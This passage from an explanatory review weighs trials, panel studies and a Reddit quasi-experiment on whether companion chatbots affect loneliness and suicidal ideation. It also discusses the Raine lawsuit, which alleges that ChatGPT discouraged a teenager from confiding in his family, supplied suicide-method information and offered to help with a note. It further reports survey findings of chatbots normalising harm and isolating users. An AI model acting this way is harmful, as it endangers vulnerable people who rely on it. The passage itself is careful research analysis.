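On average, participants in the trial were a little less lonely after four weeks and socialised a little less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial could not establish whether it contributed to either change. The time of year could have affected both, and some people may have signed up during an unusually lonely spell that would have passed anyway. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a control group and found no significant effect on social health over 21 days. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, describes a year-long panel study that found links in both directions between loneliness and chatbot use.

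The dropouts are a more serious problem than the trial's size suggests. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 (61%) did not complete it. The groups stay comparable only if similar people leave each one. If lonely participants disliked the neutral voice and quit, those who remained would look healthier even if the voice had no effect on them. The nine groups finished at similar sizes, with an average of 109 people and a minimum of 99, so no condition seems to have driven away far more people than the rest, but the kinds of people who quit may still have differed between groups.

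The conditions also differed less than their names suggest. Participants with a voice mode could type as well, because the platform gave the team no way to prevent it. And when Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers for emotional cues on the trial's conversations, the text chatbot's replies triggered them more often than those of the neutral voice or even the engaging one. Both facts would tend to shrink any difference between the groups, so the finding of "no significant effects" partly reflects how similar the chatbots were.

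OpenAI staff led the platform study, and four of the trial's eleven authors worked at the company. OpenAI has an interest in the results, and it alone holds the platform conversations, so outsiders can use the published classifier prompts on other chats but cannot repeat the original analysis. An ethics board did approve the trial, and the team registered its questions in advance. The October revision also withdrew a result that had favored OpenAI's voice product, which would be surprising if the company were simply shaping the findings to suit itself. Still, the two studies share authors, a company and a set of classifiers, so their agreement that emotional use is concentrated among a few people is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

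Neither study measured suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or deaths as an outcome. The trial's four questionnaires don't measure suicide risk, and the five broad classifiers weren't designed to detect it. Adding a question about suicide attempts would have added little, because the trial was so small and short. A small change in loneliness or dependence scores can't be converted into a change in suicide risk.

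## Studies that test cause and effect, and what individual deaths can show

Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how they would have fared without a chatbot. Other teams have run randomised trials in which some participants did something other than use a chatbot. These trials lasted three weeks or less, but they give the most direct evidence on whether a chatbot changes how lonely people feel.

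### Trials with a group that had no chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which includes satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is fairly large, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

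After one week and after two, the Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions didn't specify people, and the difference had disappeared by day 21. Replika was also less habit-forming than the word games. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it after the trial ended, compared with 62% of the word-game group. People who seek out a companion themselves may find it harder to stop than these participants did.

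In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied 296 first-semester students who spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing a short journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the 9% fall was statistically significant.

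Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found a more favourable result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). In their longest experiment, one group talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session, while another group only filled in a daily questionnaire. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, and the scores after chatting were also lower than those of the questionnaire-only group.

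| Trial | People | Length | What the others did | Effect of the chatbot on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 finished | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Li | 296 students | 14 days | Texted a student, or kept a journal | No better than the journal, worse than the student |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 finished | 7 days | Daily questionnaire | Lower straight after chatting |

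Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas's team measured it within minutes of a chat, while Li's team measured it the day after the two weeks ended. Li's students also felt better in the short term. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that they were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes the relief in the week-long experiment as acute rather than durable, because it did not build up from one session to the next. All three trials are therefore consistent with a chatbot easing loneliness temporarily but leaving people about as lonely as before.

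The comparison group's daily questionnaire took less than two minutes, so almost any pleasant 15-minute activity might have reduced loneliness more. De Freitas's team addressed this in shorter experiments, where a companion reduced loneliness more than a bot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. In one, 15 minutes with a companion helped about as much as 15 minutes with a human stranger. That stranger was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would probably never meet, whereas Li's students were texting someone at their own university who could become a friend. De Freitas also points out that those students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

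None of the three trials set out to recruit teenagers under 18, people in crisis or people already devoted to a companion chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the psychologist who supervised the student trial, told UBC that chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than for students surrounded by potential friends.

### Following the same people for a year

Panel studies cover longer periods and follow people who chose to use chatbots, but they lack random assignment. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Four months later, people who had felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company, and people who had used them more for company tended to feel more isolated.

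The second link appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image that a chatbot would not quickly change. That is plausible, but a result that appears on only one of two measures is also more likely to be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could explain both effects.

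Reverse causation is less likely when chatbot use is recorded before loneliness, but a shared cause could still affect the two at different speeds. Suppose a woman's marriage is failing. In January she starts talking to a chatbot late at night because she can't talk to her husband, and in May he moves out and she becomes much lonelier. The survey would record the chatbot use first and the loneliness second, although the failing marriage caused both.

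Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, propose that heavy use might do harm by replacing time with people. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 again about a year later. In the second survey, people spent less time with others in person if they used chatbots more intensely, used them more for companionship or told them more personal things. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

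The year between the surveys does little to support this explanation, because Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the later chatbot use and well-being that they linked to it. People who had few friends throughout would fit the pattern just as well as people who dropped their friends for a chatbot. Once the team accounted for later use, the intensity of chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The estimated effect through lost human contact was also tiny, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in chatbot use.

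The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The team applied a statistical correction, but it could only partly make up for the missing answers.

### Suicidal thoughts among users

Evidence on suicidal ideation is weaker than the evidence on loneliness, and it points in both directions. The most quoted result in favour of companions comes from a 2024 paper by Maples and colleagues, who surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal ideation. De Freitas describes this as Replika having helped to prevent suicides, but the students reported only a change in their thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the 30 might have recovered anyway. It would also have missed anyone who had died or who had quit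 Replika because it made them feel worse.

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), 202 adults with recent mental health problems described their use of AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They reported similar benefits to the others, but more reliance on the chatbot and more harmful behaviour from it. The team defined harmful behaviour as encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the person from talking to others, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Among people with active suicidal thoughts, 67% had experienced at least one of these, compared with 44% of those without. How often people used AI for support made no significant difference.

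If chatbots were causing the suicidal thoughts, heavier users would probably have reported more harmful replies, so that last result fits better with distressed people having different conversations from everyone else. But it isn't conclusive, because one bad conversation at the wrong moment could do more damage than months of ordinary ones. In the survey, people whose chatbot suggested professional or crisis help were no more likely to contact a professional, but those whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted.

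In October 2025, alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi (2025) noted in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that this is at least 1.2 million people a week, given more than 800 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT.

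Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, came closest to testing cause and effect. They compared 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" with thousands of others who posted about general-purpose assistants, voice assistants such as Alexa, or neither. They matched the groups on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, then compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. This design, a quasi-experiment, imitates a trial without assigning anyone at random. The share of posts that a program classified as suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more among the Replika users than in the comparison groups, and loneliness also rose more.

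The result deserves attention because it held in comparisons with all three groups, but it could have other explanations. The starting date was a person's first post about Replika, and they may already have been using it for months. Someone may also have turned to Replika or its forums because their life had just got worse, and matching on the previous year's average would not fully capture a recent crisis.

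The program that labelled the posts was about 90% accurate in tests, but most of the posts it flagged could still be false alarms if suicidal posts are rare. Suppose that 10 posts in every 1,000 are suicidal and that the program is right 90% of the time about both kinds of post. It will flag 9 of the 10 suicidal posts and 99 of the other 990, so 11 out of every 12 flagged posts will be false alarms. These would cancel out if they were equally common in every group, but people in Replika forums write about love, loss and loneliness far more than people in Alexa forums do. If the program mistakes some of those posts for suicidal ones, joining a Replika forum could raise a person's count of flagged posts without any change in their suicide risk.

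Replika also changed during the study. In early 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play, and De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts that found more sadness and language suggesting poor mental health afterwards. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025 had a similar but weaker effect. Some of the people Yuan and colleagues followed may have first posted because they had just lost the companion they knew. If so, the rise in distress would partly reflect losing a companion rather than having one.

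Sudden changes like these are useful to researchers because users don't choose them. Character.AI made another such change in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. A researcher could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. As with Replika, though, any difference would reflect both the effect of no longer using a companion and the distress of losing one.

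### Why suicide is so hard to study in a trial

Suicide is too rare for even a large effect of chatbots on suicide deaths to be detected in any trial so far. In 2022, the age-adjusted US suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 1,420 of every ten million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some would have talked to a chatbot in their last days, and some of those conversations would have been about suicide. If chatbots attract people at higher risk, and users start out with twice the average rate, the number would be 2,840, still with no effect from the chatbots.

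Suppose that chatbots raise the risk of suicide by 50%, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this in a one-year trial at the usual 5% significance level. They would need roughly 550,000 people with a chatbot and 550,000 without. They could expect about 117 deaths in the group with a chatbot and 78 in the group without, a difference of 39. Chance alone makes such a difference vary by about 14 (the square root of the 195 total deaths). An 80% chance of detection requires an expected difference about 2.8 times as large, or 39. To detect a 10% rise, the researchers would need more than 11 million people in each group.

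By comparison, the 981 people who completed the OpenAI and MIT trial would be expected to have about 0.01 suicides in four weeks, or one death in every 90 or so trials of that size. The absence of deaths in a small trial is therefore no evidence that chatbots are safe. Similarly, a list of users who have died is not evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate, unless someone also works out how many deaths to expect without chatbots.

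### What the death of one user can show

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in a California court four months later. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use. It also said that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. When OpenAI filed that answer, no court had ruled on what caused his death.

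The lawsuit is about whether this chatbot contributed to this death, which lawyers call specific causation, while the studies test for general causation, meaning whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide among their users in general. The answer to one question does not settle the other. Suppose that chatbots talk 700 people a year out of suicide and contribute to the deaths of 700 others. Even a perfect randomized trial would find no effect on the total number of suicides, but the families of the 700 people who died would have a legitimate complaint.

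Chatbots could also raise the risk. If they raised it by 50%, the 1,420 deaths in the earlier example would become 2,130, of which 710 would not otherwise have happened that year. If we knew only that a person had used a chatbot and died by suicide, the chance that the chatbot made the difference would be 710 in 2,130, or one in three. A better estimate would require information about that person, such as their chat logs.

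Chat logs can show what Adam wrote and when, whether ChatGPT gave him information he did not already have, whether it encouraged him to confide in someone or to keep his plans secret, and whether those plans became more specific before or after particular replies. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because its filters underestimated how serious a message was. It also said it was looking for ways to make safeguards carry over from one conversation to the next. This makes the family's account more plausible, but Adam's own transcripts are needed to establish whether those failures occurred in his case and whether they mattered.

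No transcript can show what he would have done without ChatGPT. He might have found the same information through a search engine, or he might have told his mother. The logs also omit anything he didn't type, including conversations at home and at school. A history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out that the chatbot contributed, since a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply, 100 referrals to a helpline do not rule out that the reply harmed him.

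It would help to compare his logs with those of people who had similar conversations and survived. OpenAI holds more of those conversations than anyone else, but its logs rarely show what happened to the user afterwards. A user who stops writing may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot.
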